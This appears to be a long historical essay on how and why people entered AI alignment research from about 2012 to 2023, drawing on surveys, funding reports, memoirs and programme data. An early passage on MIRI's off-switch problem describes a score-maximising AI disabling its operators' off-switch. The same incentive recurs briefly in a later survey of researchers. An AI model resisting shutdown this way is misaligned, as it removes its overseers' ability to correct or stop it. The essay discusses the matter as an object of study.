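### Alignment as a mathematics problem

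Between about 2012 and 2014, MIRI's staff often told people that alignment was more a mathematics problem than a programming problem, and they tried to break it into small puzzles that mathematicians would enjoy. This made sense at the time because no existing system was capable enough to misbehave in the ways they feared, so there was little to experiment on. A theorem about any agent that pursues a goal might still apply to a machine nobody had designed yet.

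The off-switch is one example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if its operators switch it off first, and that there is a 30% chance they will. The system can expect 7 points if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch, so a system that maximises its score will disable it. Awarding 10 points for being switched off too would remove that incentive, but it would give the system no reason to keep the switch working. If maintaining the switch lost it a tenth of a point, the system would let the switch fail. MIRI's researchers looked for a rule that avoided both of these faults and several others, and reported that no proposal met all their requirements.

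Someone who likes proofs can work on MIRI's puzzles with pencil and paper, without believing that such machines are coming soon. MIRI could therefore attract people through curiosity and hope that concern would follow. It is doubtful that this happened often. In 2026, people who had followed the institute for years were still asking whether the puzzles had ever won over a mathematician who would otherwise have ignored the argument.

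Part of the trouble was that many of the problems had not yet been stated mathematically. One was to say what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true, which an agent may need to consider when it reasons about choices it will not make. Someone has to decide what this means before anyone can prove anything about it, and that is philosophical work. One veteran later extended the slogan to say that alignment might look like a mathematics problem but was more of a conceptual one. A mathematician used to well-posed questions could easily have cared about the danger and still found the work unappealing.

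By early 2017, MIRI had broadened its research while continuing its theoretical work. In its March newsletter, MIRI (2017) listed new work on decision theory, including a puzzle in which two identical agents must each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But because they reason identically, they will make the same choice, and both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. The newsletter also described a machine learning agenda and announced that MIRI researcher Andrew Critch was starting two years at a new centre at Berkeley.

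### The first machine-learning researchers

In 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much larger public with *Superintelligence*, which argues that AI could become vastly more intelligent than people and might then wipe them out. Readers who were persuaded did not necessarily change careers. One frightened reader remembered a friend saying there was plenty of time, because experts expected powerful AI to take at least another 40 years.

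David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, had started before the book came out. In his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, he writes that, as far as he knows, he was the second person to enter AI largely because he feared human extinction. In late 2012 he was giving up on a career in music and considering graduate school in seven subjects when he took Hinton's free online course. He had thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, but by the end of an afternoon he thought it was a couple of decades away and knew he had to join a group working on neural networks.

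Striking model releases affect people in much the same way now. Krueger already worried that competition would drive people to replace themselves with machines, and the course changed only when he expected it to happen. He was also pleased, because he felt he was in on an important secret and, as he writes in the second part of the memoir, saw a chance to catch the wave of deep learning. So even the earliest entrants could be motivated by both the mission and excitement about a rising technology.

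When Krueger arrived in Montreal in 2013, he expected that AI researchers either had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't thought about it. Most hadn't thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and the others looked at him as if he were crazy. After *Superintelligence* came out, his supervisor Yoshua Bengio attributed the public's concern to too much science fiction. Krueger objected on the research group's mailing list, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 of them his and 11 Bengio's. He remembers virtually everyone he spoke to in those years mocking the idea.

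By 2016 the mockery had mostly given way to politeness. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described the subject in machine learning terms, and a leading conference had held its first workshop on it. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they said that was cool and described their own work. He felt they were treating him like a cult member. Bengio now thought it was good for a few people to work on the problem, while Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

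Other evidence partly supports this account. In a 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers reported by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, two thirds rated one version of the problem at least moderately important, and a third thought it at least as valuable to work on as other problems in the field. This fits the polite phase, since respondents can call a problem important without spending any time on it. But it also suggests that open hostility came from a vocal part of the profession. Public dismissals continued. *The Need for ML Safety Researchers* (2018) quotes a press report in which Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the worry about superintelligence "very much a fringe argument" among AI scientists. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares academics' old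 suspicion of the field to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion.

The harm Krueger describes is embarrassment more than a lost career. He trained in one of the best deep-learning groups in the world just before those skills became extremely valuable, so he would still have had excellent prospects if he had changed his mind about the danger. Someone who spent the same years on decision theory at MIRI had much less to fall back on. Joining MIRI is therefore better evidence of commitment, or at least of indifference to a conventional career, than studying machine learning while worrying about its consequences.

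People could also be concerned about AI without expecting doom. Toner told The Cognitive Revolution that she had never thought AI was definitely going to kill everyone. She expected a huge technological change, probably in her lifetime, and wanted to help it go better. Even that expectation needed defending at the time. In the first post on her Substack, she points to a 2016 essay that devoted 8,500 words to justifying a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. She also felt she was arriving late because the deep-learning boom was already in full swing, though ten years later the same start date counts as early.

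### How they came across the idea

The best early survey comes from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the field. In 2020 it surveyed people who were doing, or considering, work to improve the long-run future. Much of that work concerned risks from AI, but the sample also included people in biosecurity and community-building, and the published results do not separate these groups. Of the 242 people invited, 217 took part, a high response rate for a questionnaire that took about three hours.

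Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey had typically first met these ideas as students, at a median age of 20 and in a median year of 2015. Someone they knew was involved in 36% of cases, but no single name came up more than twice. School and university classes were the first contact for only about 4%, and Bostrom's own writing for even fewer. Some met his arguments second-hand through the popular blog Wait But Why, and others must have read him after finding these ideas another way. *Superintelligence* seems to have persuaded people already familiar with these ideas more often than it brought in newcomers.

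The survey, which sought people whose promise its organisers had noticed since mid-2017, also found that most had known of the ideas for two to four years before that. Entry dates are therefore a poor guide to what first attracted someone. A person who read about superintelligence in 2015 might start work in 2018, after the excitement had passed, and look like a member of a bust cohort.

The respondents had unusual academic backgrounds. In Open Philanthropy's figures, 39% had a doctorate or were working on one, and 68% had studied science, engineering or mathematics, compared with about 45% of Harvard undergraduates. Some 44% had been undergraduates at one of the world's top 15 universities, compared with about 15% in a broader survey of effective altruism, the movement for doing as much good as possible, from which many respondents came.

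The way the organisers selected people explains some of this. Well-connected advisers nominated people whose careers they thought especially valuable, so anyone outside the advisers' networks had little chance of being included. The rules also tended to leave out people who had been around early but hadn't achieved anything impressive. The published tables record how people first heard the ideas, not why they acted on them. Open Philanthropy also warned that, on one question about their younger selves, respondents might want to seem as if they had always been sympathetic, or might misremember their old beliefs as closer to their present ones.

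### Early arguments about growth

By mid-2017, 80,000 Hours and other effective altruists were steering a lot of people into alignment research, according to *Looking into AI Risk* (2017), written by a programmer who doubted that the field was a valuable place to work. Some people already in the field worried about the effects of a larger intake.

In the comments under *“Taking AI Risk Seriously” (thoughts by Critch)*, a LessWrong post that summarises Critch's opinions, one commenter asked whether anyone had tried hiring skilled people who did not share the community's values, since insisting on shared values seemed to be a major bottleneck. Another replied that when he began, he was not much invested in the problem and wanted attention on LessWrong. He said another contributor had admitted to something similar, and he advised offering what other fields offer, such as feedback, popularity,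 citations and money.

A third commenter was happy for good work to earn status among people who understood it, but wary of serious money or prestige in the wider world. Those rewards could attract many people who did not know how to contribute and had an incentive to blur the distinction between important and unimportant work. The commenter expected newcomers who wanted prestige to push for redefining AI safety to include something already respectable, such as making self-driving cars safer, because that would be easier than raising the standing of work on the hard problem.

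The man who had wanted attention answered that people have achieved a great deal by paying others who didn't share their aims. The danger is that the person paying can't tell good work from bad, but he thought alignment research was unusually easy to evaluate, easier than a builder's or programmer's work. Another commenter added that AI had become one of the most prestigious academic fields in the 2010s, and that progress had sped up despite the plentiful hype this attracted.

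The reply about evaluation is right about proofs but much less convincing about importance. A referee can check a theorem about off-switches line by line without knowing whether it will make any real system safer. Robert Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, describes the earlier work as "frustrating and low feedback", and the third commenter's worry is most convincing for a field with little feedback. The comparison with AI has the same weakness, because a bad idea for making systems more capable tends to fail a benchmark or produce a product nobody wants, while alignment in the 2010s had few equivalent tests. But the commenters were disagreeing about a boom that had not yet happened, and none of them had evidence of standards falling.

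Another risk was that people persuaded to work on AI safety would go into capabilities research instead. The AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops provide an example. They ran about nine times a year from February 2018, and aimed to introduce programmers and computer scientists to AI risk and find recruits for MIRI. Someone who helped run them between 2018 and 2020 later described their own most obvious success at persuasion, a participant who had seemed quite uninterested in AI safety but reported, by the end of their conversations, having decided to work on it. A few months later, the participant left a job outside machine learning to do capabilities research at OpenAI, and was still doing it years afterwards.

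This organiser still guessed that the workshops had done more good than harm, and we can't tell from one case how often such things happened. But the case does illustrate that persuading someone that AI matters is different from persuading them to make it safer. The participant may have been sincere at the workshop. OpenAI offered good pay and a part in something momentous, and a person could easily believe that the best way to improve safety was from inside the company. Interest in AI risk could therefore lead people to capabilities work well before ChatGPT made either fashionable.

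### What low pay selected for

The usual argument in favor of the early cohort is that nobody would have joined for the money, and this is broadly true. *Changes in Funding in the AI Safety Field* describes some of the small groups forming at the end of 2016 as mostly paying little or nothing, and a machine-learning researcher could earn far more elsewhere.

But money was not the only reward. The commenter who had started out wanting attention on LessWrong could get it for free, and a good post might win him the respect of people he admired. Low pay doesn't deter someone like that. A small community may even suit him, because he has fewer rivals and everybody reads the same forum. His case also shows that a person can enter for status and come to care about the problem later.

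Access mattered at least as much as motive. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would devote themselves to alignment if they understood the argument. If 5% of them have come across it and half of those can live on a small grant, 25 will enter. If 60% later come across it and salaries are good enough for all of them, 600 will enter, and the additional 575 will be just as committed as the first 25. Both exposure to the argument and money did limit who entered the early field. Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, describes the rationalist community around LessWrong as tending to be "non-impoverished, and male", and mostly white, Asian or Jewish. An unpaid year is far easier for a graduate with savings or well-off parents.

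The early cohort had also joined a field that colleagues likened to a cult. People who can bear that are probably better than most at acting on an unpopular belief that is true, but they may be just as good at clinging to one that is false. Their taste for the unconventional could also have influenced which research problems appealed to them. This doesn't make them less sincere, but some of what set them apart may reflect temperament rather than devotion.

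Some people were willing to join and did not get in. In *AIRCS Workshop*, Arthur describes attending a workshop and failing to get a job at MIRI. The recruiter who dealt with him called him a really smart, good programmer, with less background in AI safety than many candidates. Even when alignment was unfashionable, then, employers chose among applicants, partly for their familiarity with the community's ideas. Histories of the period rarely mention people like Arthur, or those who worked on the problem for a year and gave up.

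## GPT-3 and new philanthropic money, 2020 to October 2022

By the summer of 2022, someone in Arthur's position had many more ways into alignment research. Language models had given AI companies a commercial reason to care whether their systems did what users wanted, and wealthy donors were funding courses, fellowships and career changes. Both developments raised *w*, the pay and standing alignment could offer, but they appealed to rather different people.

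### Why GPT-3 made alignment useful

GPT-3 could write stories, translate and answer questions, but getting it to do any of these on request took skill. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from following instructions. When a user asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced several more story assignments, presumably because web pages that contain one assignment often contain others. After some further training, the same model wrote the story.

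*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team trained GPT-3 to follow instructions in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model to predict their rankings. Finally, the team trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly. Researchers had first developed this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), on simulated robots and Atari games.

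The contractors preferred the result, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with less than a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the full-sized GPT-3. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing GPT-3 needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, investing in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

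A company could now hire alignment researchers just to improve its product. The work also gave researchers quick feedback, which alignment research had lacked in the 2010s, because people could compare a model's answers before and after a change. Like the cancer researchers Fujimura studied, scientists could take up the problem simply because it had become practical.

InstructGPT did much less to address the older worries. It usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and its output was more toxic than GPT-3's when users asked for toxic text. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work on current models did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman ones, but noted that several proposals for aligning superhuman systems rely on RLHF. The same research could therefore attract both people who feared human extinction and people who just wanted chatbots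 to answer their questions.

### Practical newcomers and worried professors

Krueger, who became a professor shortly after GPT-3's release, remembers being surprised that so few AI researchers had taken up alignment out of curiosity, since it offered foundational puzzles of the kind scientists usually love. In his account, interest surged from 2020 because alignment methods made language models more useful. Most AI researchers who took up the subject then did not seriously engage with the risk of extinction. Within a few years, he writes, their default view was that there was obviously an alignment problem, but not an existential risk.

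From 2021, and more often in 2022, other researchers came to him because they were frightened. Some were professors who had been in AI at least as long as he had. The practical newcomers had asked him what alignment was and how it worked, but these researchers told him he had been right about the danger and asked what to do.

If Krueger is right, the same few years of progress brought people in through two of the mechanisms described earlier. For the practical newcomers, alignment became more rewarding work. The worried professors already had secure careers, but their belief about the danger changed, which raised *m*. An observer who saw only that more AI researchers were publishing on alignment would have struggled to tell the two groups apart.

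Krueger's account is one person's memory of the people who approached him. He was known for worrying about extinction, which gave frightened professors a reason to seek him out, so he probably met more of them than most of his colleagues did. But he also describes the subject as still close to taboo, with worried researchers dropping hints to see how others would react, so some of those who asked him only technical questions may have been worried too.

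He also remembers meeting about half a dozen students at every AI conference who wanted to work on alignment but whose supervisors called it a waste of time. They were entering the field during a boom in language models but still had to defy supervisors who controlled their careers, much as Krueger had in Montreal. The surge was small at first, and safety papers at research conferences rose most steeply only after 2023.

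### The Future Fund

The new philanthropic money came largely from effective altruists, with the sharpest increase coming from FTX. The FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022. The fund's staff planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said they could in principle spend up to $1 billion. The fund reported that by June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

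Only $20 million of this went to AI, in 76 grants, compared with $30 million for biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes. But funding one person's career change costs little. The fund had made more than 30 grants, from $1,450 to $175,000, for people to develop skills or switch careers. It also reported more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research and study, mainly in AI safety.

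Many of the small grants came through regranting. The fund gave more than 100 people their own grantmaking budgets, which ranged from $100,000 to a few million dollars but were mostly near the lower end. It usually approved their choices within 72 hours. One regrantor admired a law student's paper on biological weapons and recommended paying the student to work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved the grant within a day, in time for the student to turn down a law firm. Although the grant was for biosecurity rather than alignment, it is a clear example of a funder outbidding the best alternative of someone who had already written about the problem without pay.

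The fund tested more directly whether money would attract outsiders. It publicised an open call for three weeks, with an easy application form, and its staff hoped to hear from technology founders who had read about existential risk but had never worked on it. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, about 4%. Most of the applications that interested the staff came from effective altruists or people already working in the fund's areas.

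This suggests that money alone did not bring in many outsiders with ideas the fund liked. Many of the roughly 1,600 rejected applicants may still have been outsiders who came for the money. The staff may also have found it easier to see the merit of a proposal from someone who shared their vocabulary.

Spending kept rising over the summer. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) reports the fund's own figures for 1 September, which include both promised and completed grants. FTX collapsed in November.

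### Courses and the first open MATS round

Courses had begun to grow before the Future Fund existed. In late 2020, the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge, England, was a reading group where newcomers felt lost and often didn't come back. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, offered to write a curriculum, which became the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Fundamentals course. Ten leaders of local groups tried it in early 2021. For the next round, that summer, an organiser expected about 50 applications and received around 260. Many people were stuck at home during the pandemic, which may have helped.

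BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course impact* reports 450 applications and 342 offers for the round that began in January 2022. BlueDot, which now runs the course, puts the cost at about £440 per student.

MATS, a mentored research fellowship in AI safety, first opened applications to everyone in summer 2022. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and 7 mentors, from organisations including OpenAI and MIRI. The fellows spent five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, doing their own research with a mentor's guidance. MATS accepted 33% of applicants, a far higher share than in later years. If everyone it accepted took part, about 95 people applied.

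| | Applications | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, summer 2021 | about 260 | 168 | about 65% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals, early 2022 | 450 | 342 | 76% |
| MATS, summer 2022 | about 95 | 31 | 33% |
| Future Fund open call, early 2022 | over 1,700 | 69 | 4% |

The course became easier to get into because the number of places doubled while applications rose by about 70%. It accepted three quarters of its applicants, so the people who took it probably had much the same mix of motives as those who applied. This resembled the pure funding boom in the invented example much more than a rush of applicants competing for a few openings.

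Many of the people on the 2022 course seem to have already been looking for a way into AI safety. BlueDot Impact judged from their applications that 18 of the 342 were already working in the field. By 2024 it counted 123 working in it more or less full-time. Of the 105 who had joined since, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work in AI safety, and 20 had not. BlueDot believes that the course helped the 85 find suitable work sooner, and that most of the 20 would be doing something else if they hadn't taken it.

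So about four in five of the new workers were already interested before the course began and before the Future Fund opened. The true share may be lower, since applicants had a reason to sound committed. BlueDot was evaluating its own course, partly by looking for signs of safety work on people's LinkedIn pages and websites. ChatGPT was released between the course and the count, so some of the 105 may have decided to join the field only after that.

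MATS's organisers similarly argued in their call for applications that spring that many potential alignment researchers had the talent but lacked contacts, peers, financial stability or an appetite for risk. In October, SERI MATS, as the programme was then called, was recruiting for its next round with 17 mentors, more than twice as many as in the summer.

### Students who were paid to learn

The non-profit Center for AI Safety ran ML Safety Scholars in the summer of 2022, with up to $490,000 from the Future Fund. The programme paid students, mostly undergraduates, to study machine learning and AI safety for ten weeks, and asked them directly about money. Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, wrote a detailed report on it.

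Most of the 63 graduates said they wouldn't have taken part without the stipend, but only five said it was their main reason. A student who needs to earn money over the summer can't spend those months studying unpaid, however much they care about AI. The first answer alone could therefore be badly misleading about why students took part.

Graduates had to complete the anonymous survey before receiving their final payment, so all of them did. The 41 students who dropped out did not take it. Eight of them had plagiarised, and Woodside thought at least two students had enrolled intending to copy every assignment, with no interest in the subject. If all eight plagiarists came for the money, at least 13 of the 104 students did, or one in eight. The other dropouts mostly gave reasons such as illness, family problems or other commitments, which are weak evidence of why they enrolled.

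The stipend also came with a lot of work. Nearly half the graduates spent more than 30 hours a week on the programme, which would have put off many people who only wanted easy money. Two thirds of the graduates had already read a book about AI safety, and 90% had already had some contact with AI safety or effective altruism.

### What other AI researchers thought

Everyone in these programmes had chosen to apply. To find out what AI researchers in general thought, Vael Gates interviewed 97 of them in February and March 2022, for 40 to 60 minutes each. In *Interviews*, Gates reports that 92 were selected at random from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences and the other five came from recommendations. Nearly two years after GPT-3, 76% of the 97 had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

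Gates put two arguments to the researchers, one that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that this is dangerous, and the other that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. They were divided on both. Gates then discussed working on alignment with 55 of them, and 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive.

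Some of the people who weren't interested said the problem wasn't theirs to solve, because they had other priorities, skills or positions. Others wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems, or felt they were too far from the frontier of AI to be useful.

Accepting the argument about designers' intentions made little difference to people's interest in working on alignment. Among those who gave clear answers on both subjects, 12 of the 37 who accepted the argument were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 4 of the 13 who did not accept it. But no one who thought advanced AI would never arrive was interested. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates suggests that many people took the question to be about whether they were free to add a project close to their existing research.

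This supports Krueger's view that practical usefulness brought in more AI researchers than concern did. It also suggests that a striking model could matter to researchers both by convincing them that advanced AI is possible and by giving them something to experiment on. But the numbers are small, and Gates tended not to ask about alignment work when someone had rejected the arguments. One person, who knew whose answers they were, did most of the sorting into categories.

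Researchers' stated interest in alignment research was also a poor guide to what they did next. Five or six months later, 82 of the 86 researchers Gates contacted replied. About half said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, but this could easily be chance. Eleven of the 13 interested researchers replied, and if they were as likely as the other respondents to do something new at work, there was about a one in six chance that none of them would.

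Some evidence suggests that newer researchers were more receptive. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that, in AI Impacts' survey of machine-learning researchers from June to August 2022, those with five years' experience or less rated the risks of advanced AI higher than more experienced researchers did. Gates, however, found little difference by age, and the people who rejected the arguments were, if anything, slightly younger.

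The AI Impacts result, if it is right, could have more than one cause. Researchers with at most five years' experience had entered AI since about 2017, when the subject was already becoming respectable, so they may have been a different cohort. Or junior researchers in any period may find it easier to accept that their field is dangerous, because they have invested less in it. We can't distinguish these explanations with a single survey. In either case, machine learning was growing rapidly and filling with junior people, who would have been easier for alignment to recruit.

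The same analysis covers a survey that the charity AI Safety Support ran in early 2021 among people interested in the field. Respondents in industry worried more about funding than academics did, and wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. Academics were more interested in reading lists, overviews and project ideas. One of the survey's organisers estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, so they were hardly typical of either profession. The difference makes sense, though, because academics can often change topic and keep their salary, whereas engineers usually have to leave their job. Stipends and salaries were therefore probably most important for engineers and students, while academics mainly needed a problem they could work on.

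## ChatGPT and the FTX collapse, November 2022 to 2024

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund, which had been paying people to study alignment or change careers, could no longer pay all the grants it had promised. Nineteen days later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot trained in much the same way as InstructGPT. Public interest in AI grew rapidly just as charitable funding for alignment research fell.

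Money and attention rose together in most other years, so this period is the field's closest thing to a test of which one brings people in. If most newcomers had been drawn by grants, applications should have dropped after November 2022.

Applications rose instead, but this is a poor test. Hardly any programme could have run an application round in the nineteen days between FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release, so every before-and-after comparison mixes their effects. Technology companies were also cutting staff, which lowered *o* for the engineers whom alignment programmes hoped to recruit. Meta alone announced 11,000 layoffs in the week that FTX failed.

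The collapse also hurt the reputation of effective altruism, through which many people had found the field. The careers charity 80,000 Hours (2023) wrote that it regretted presenting Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder, as a positive example of one of its recommended careers. Its chief executive had to take leave to run its parent charity. Some people who cared about AI risk and would have worked for very little pay may have stayed away because the scandal embarrassed them. The resulting fall in applications would then have looked like a response to reduced funding.

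Biosecurity would make a reasonable comparison group. It depended on many of the same donors and also lost the Future Fund, but it had no equivalent of ChatGPT. If applications to work on biosecurity fell while those for alignment rose, the difference would be a rough estimate of the effect of attention. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, and fading interest in the pandemic would complicate it.

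### How far the money fell

Open Philanthropy, the field's largest remaining funder, responded to the collapse by pausing most new grants for work on the long-run future, including AI risk. During the pause, it honored its existing commitments, kept considering urgent requests, and invited applications from people the collapse had left without funding.

The pause lasted only about a month. To set a new standard, Open Philanthropy staff ranked nearly all the grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders, and worked out how far down the list they could afford to fund. They estimated that 40% to 70% of the money they had given would still qualify. But Open Philanthropy expected its total spending on this work to stay level or rise. It had raised its standard partly because other funders had gone and Meta's share price, on which its wealth depended, had fallen,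 and partly because more people with good projects were now applying for money. So some of what applicants experienced as a funding bust came from more people applying.

The best record of individual applicants comes from the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller charity that pays for research stipends, career changes and programmes such as MATS. Its payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023. Applications had therefore nearly doubled before ChatGPT, and they kept rising after the much richer Future Fund failed. However, these figures include applicants in other fields, such as biosecurity and forecasting, and some of the new applicants might otherwise have applied to the Future Fund.

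The fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022. Bergal and colleagues estimate that it would have rejected 28% of the grants it made earlier that year under the new standard. It still spent about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and by 3 July it had only enough reserves for one more month at that rate. It put on hold about 40% of the grants it wanted to make.

Its next report, *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), shows that the fund accepted 19% of applications in those eleven months, down from 37% from January 2022 to April 2023. One of the fund's managers attributed the drop partly to the higher standard and partly to a probable rise in spam applications. But the share that the fund rejected without a full evaluation fell from about 25% to 19%, so a rise in hopeless applications can't be the main reason.

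The later report covers 825 applications, or 75 a month, fewer than in early 2023. Perhaps people stopped applying once they heard how poor the odds were, in which case money did matter to them. The first rush of interest after ChatGPT may also have passed.

Lightspeed Grants, another 2023 funding round, received about 600 requests totaling around $150 million. One evaluator identified $15 million to $20 million of grants that he would have made by his usual standard, but guessed that the round would distribute only $5 million to $10 million. At least in this round, projects that the previous year's funders would have considered good enough could go unfunded.

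Money was scarcer in some places than in others. *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (Anchorage Daily News, July 2023) described a new Open Philanthropy fellowship that could pay student leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus expenses. AI companies were hiring too. Zhang and colleagues believed that Anthropic had recruited some of the independent researchers they had supported in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. The Long-Term Future Fund became stricter about interpretability grants, partly because other funders and employers now wanted this research.

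Charitable grants therefore fell while attention rose, but it is much less clear that pay and jobs fell overall. *w* had fallen for someone hoping to live on a stipend and work alone, but it had probably risen for a good engineer whom a company might hire. Such an engineer could sensibly accept a small grant, or even a few unpaid months, as a route to a large salary.

Funders knew that pay affects who applies. Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, used industry pay minus 30% as a rough guide for stipends. He wanted to avoid losing talented people to industry without attracting people who expected little supervision and hoped to get away with showing little progress. After FTX failed, he wondered whether stipends should be much lower, even if that meant losing talent. He also thought growing concern about AI might bring in more researchers and push wages down, which he would have welcomed.

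### Requests for advice and courses

Applications for career advice also rose after ChatGPT's release, but more slowly than before. The figures below come from the 80,000 Hours (2025) review of its recent work, and the percentages and ratios are calculated from them.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for advice | 909 | 2,193 | 5,663 | 7,949 | 9,444 |
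| Rise on previous year | | 141% | 158% | 40% | 19% |
| Advice calls held | 284 | 831 | 1,423 | 1,507 | 1,317 |
| Clicks per job advertised | 81 | 69 | 100 | 150 | 175 |

ChatGPT was available for only one month of 2022, so it can't explain much of that year's jump. Advertising explains more, as 80,000 Hours increased its marketing budget from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022. In late 2021, it had also changed its website to get more people to apply for advice. Growth might have slowed in 2023 because the effects of these changes had worn off, which could hide a real surge of interest after ChatGPT.

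80,000 Hours continued advertising, spending $4.8 million from 2023 to mid-2025. It then cut back after concluding that its adverts were not attracting especially promising users as cheaply as it wanted. Advertising can easily increase applications, so a rise in their number is weak evidence that more people are committed. Many of these applicants were also interested in other causes, since 80,000 Hours did not make AI its main focus until 2025.

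Clicks on its job board are more suggestive, because they follow the opposite pattern. Clicks per vacancy fell in 2021, when applications for advice were soaring, and rose by half in 2023, as interest in jobs grew much faster than the number advertised. But clicking on an advert takes no commitment, and people who had just lost their jobs at technology companies had good reason to click on many.

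Advisers did not keep up with applications, holding 31 calls for every 100 applications in 2020 and 14 in 2024. Much of the additional interest therefore never led to a conversation with an adviser.

Course enrolment depended heavily on how many courses BlueDot Impact could run. At the start of 2023 it did no marketing and could launch a course only every four or five months. By the end of the year it had automated enough of the work to launch one every month with the same number of staff. BlueDot Impact says more than 2,000 people graduated from its AI safety courses between 2022 and early 2024, but that total includes people who enrolled both before and after ChatGPT's release.

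BlueDot had begun advertising by the spring of 2024. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, BlueDot employee Adam Jones (2024) tried to work out how much effort to put into paid adverts, but too few people had come through them for a useful analysis. Unlike the figures for career advice, BlueDot's growth in 2023 probably owes little to advertising, but it may owe as much to better administration as to ChatGPT.

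### MATS in 2023

MATS took applications for its summer 2023 programme from 8 April to 7 May, according to the SERI MATS (2023) announcement, starting a few weeks after GPT-4 came out. It received 461 applications and accepted 69 people, or 15%. The previous summer it had accepted a third of what was probably about 95 applicants, so applications grew roughly fivefold while places little more than doubled.

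This looks much more like an attention boom than the summer of 2022 did, and less of it is due to advertising. MATS had announced the round more widely than before, on Twitter and through Rob Miles's video channels. The organisers expected this to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but had not seen a massive influx from those sources. Even without ChatGPT, MATS would also have been better known in its fourth round than in its first open one.

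Applications to MATS fell slightly, to 429, for the winter of 2023–24, and it again accepted 15%. Together with the Long-Term Future Fund's figures, this suggests that interest jumped in early 2023 and then levelled off for a while.

MATS was short of money and its mentors had limited time, so it could not take everyone it wanted. Mentors set difficult questions and tasks, knowing that these would discourage some promising people. Their acceptance rates ranged from zero, for one mentor, to 31%. Because selection was this strict, the 69 people who got in may have had quite different motives from the 392 who did not.

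Sixty people went on to the main part of the summer programme. About a third were students, and 23% had a doctorate or were working on one. MATS asked them what they would otherwise have done that summer and let them give more than one answer. Half said they might have done research on their own, 46% that they might have studied independently, and 41% that they might have worked at a technology company.

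The participants' comments make those percentages easier to interpret. Without MATS, one would have been working on a doctoral thesis in "pure mathematics, probably unrelated to alignment", and another would have been "supporting ML capabilities research in a non-lead role". For these two, the programme redirected at least a summer's work. Others would have spent the summer on alignment anyway, with less help, and one expected to have done the same internship remotely, in a much worse environment. The comments show that the 2023 intake included both people whom MATS had diverted into alignment and people who were already pursuing it, but they don't explain why any of them cared about it.

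After that summer, MATS asked its alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. Participants had received $40 an hour, or about $6,400 for a month of full-time work. On average, alumni would have taken part for $2,160 a month, and 35% would have done it for free. MATS cut the stipend to $30 an hour for the winter, a rate that 85% of those it asked would have accepted. The cut allowed it to admit about 18 more people.

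This is some of the best evidence about money from the period, because alumni gave a figure for pay rather than a list of ideals. But it understates how much money mattered. The alumni already knew they had found the programme valuable, and people who needed more than MATS paid never became alumni. Some explained their low figures by mentioning savings or a job to go back to. They may also have seen the programme as an investment in a well-paid career. Mentors judged that 41% of the winter participants they assessed could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year.

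For participants who didn't get such an offer, the shortage of grants was a problem. Over the winter programme, participants reported that most obstacles to a career in AI safety shrank, but that funding became a bigger one. They were finishing their training just as the funders most likely to support independent research were turning more people down.

### What the pause letter's signatories wanted

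In March 2023, a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risk, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. More than 50,000 people signed it. The signatures might seem to show that many experts had begun to fear human extinction.

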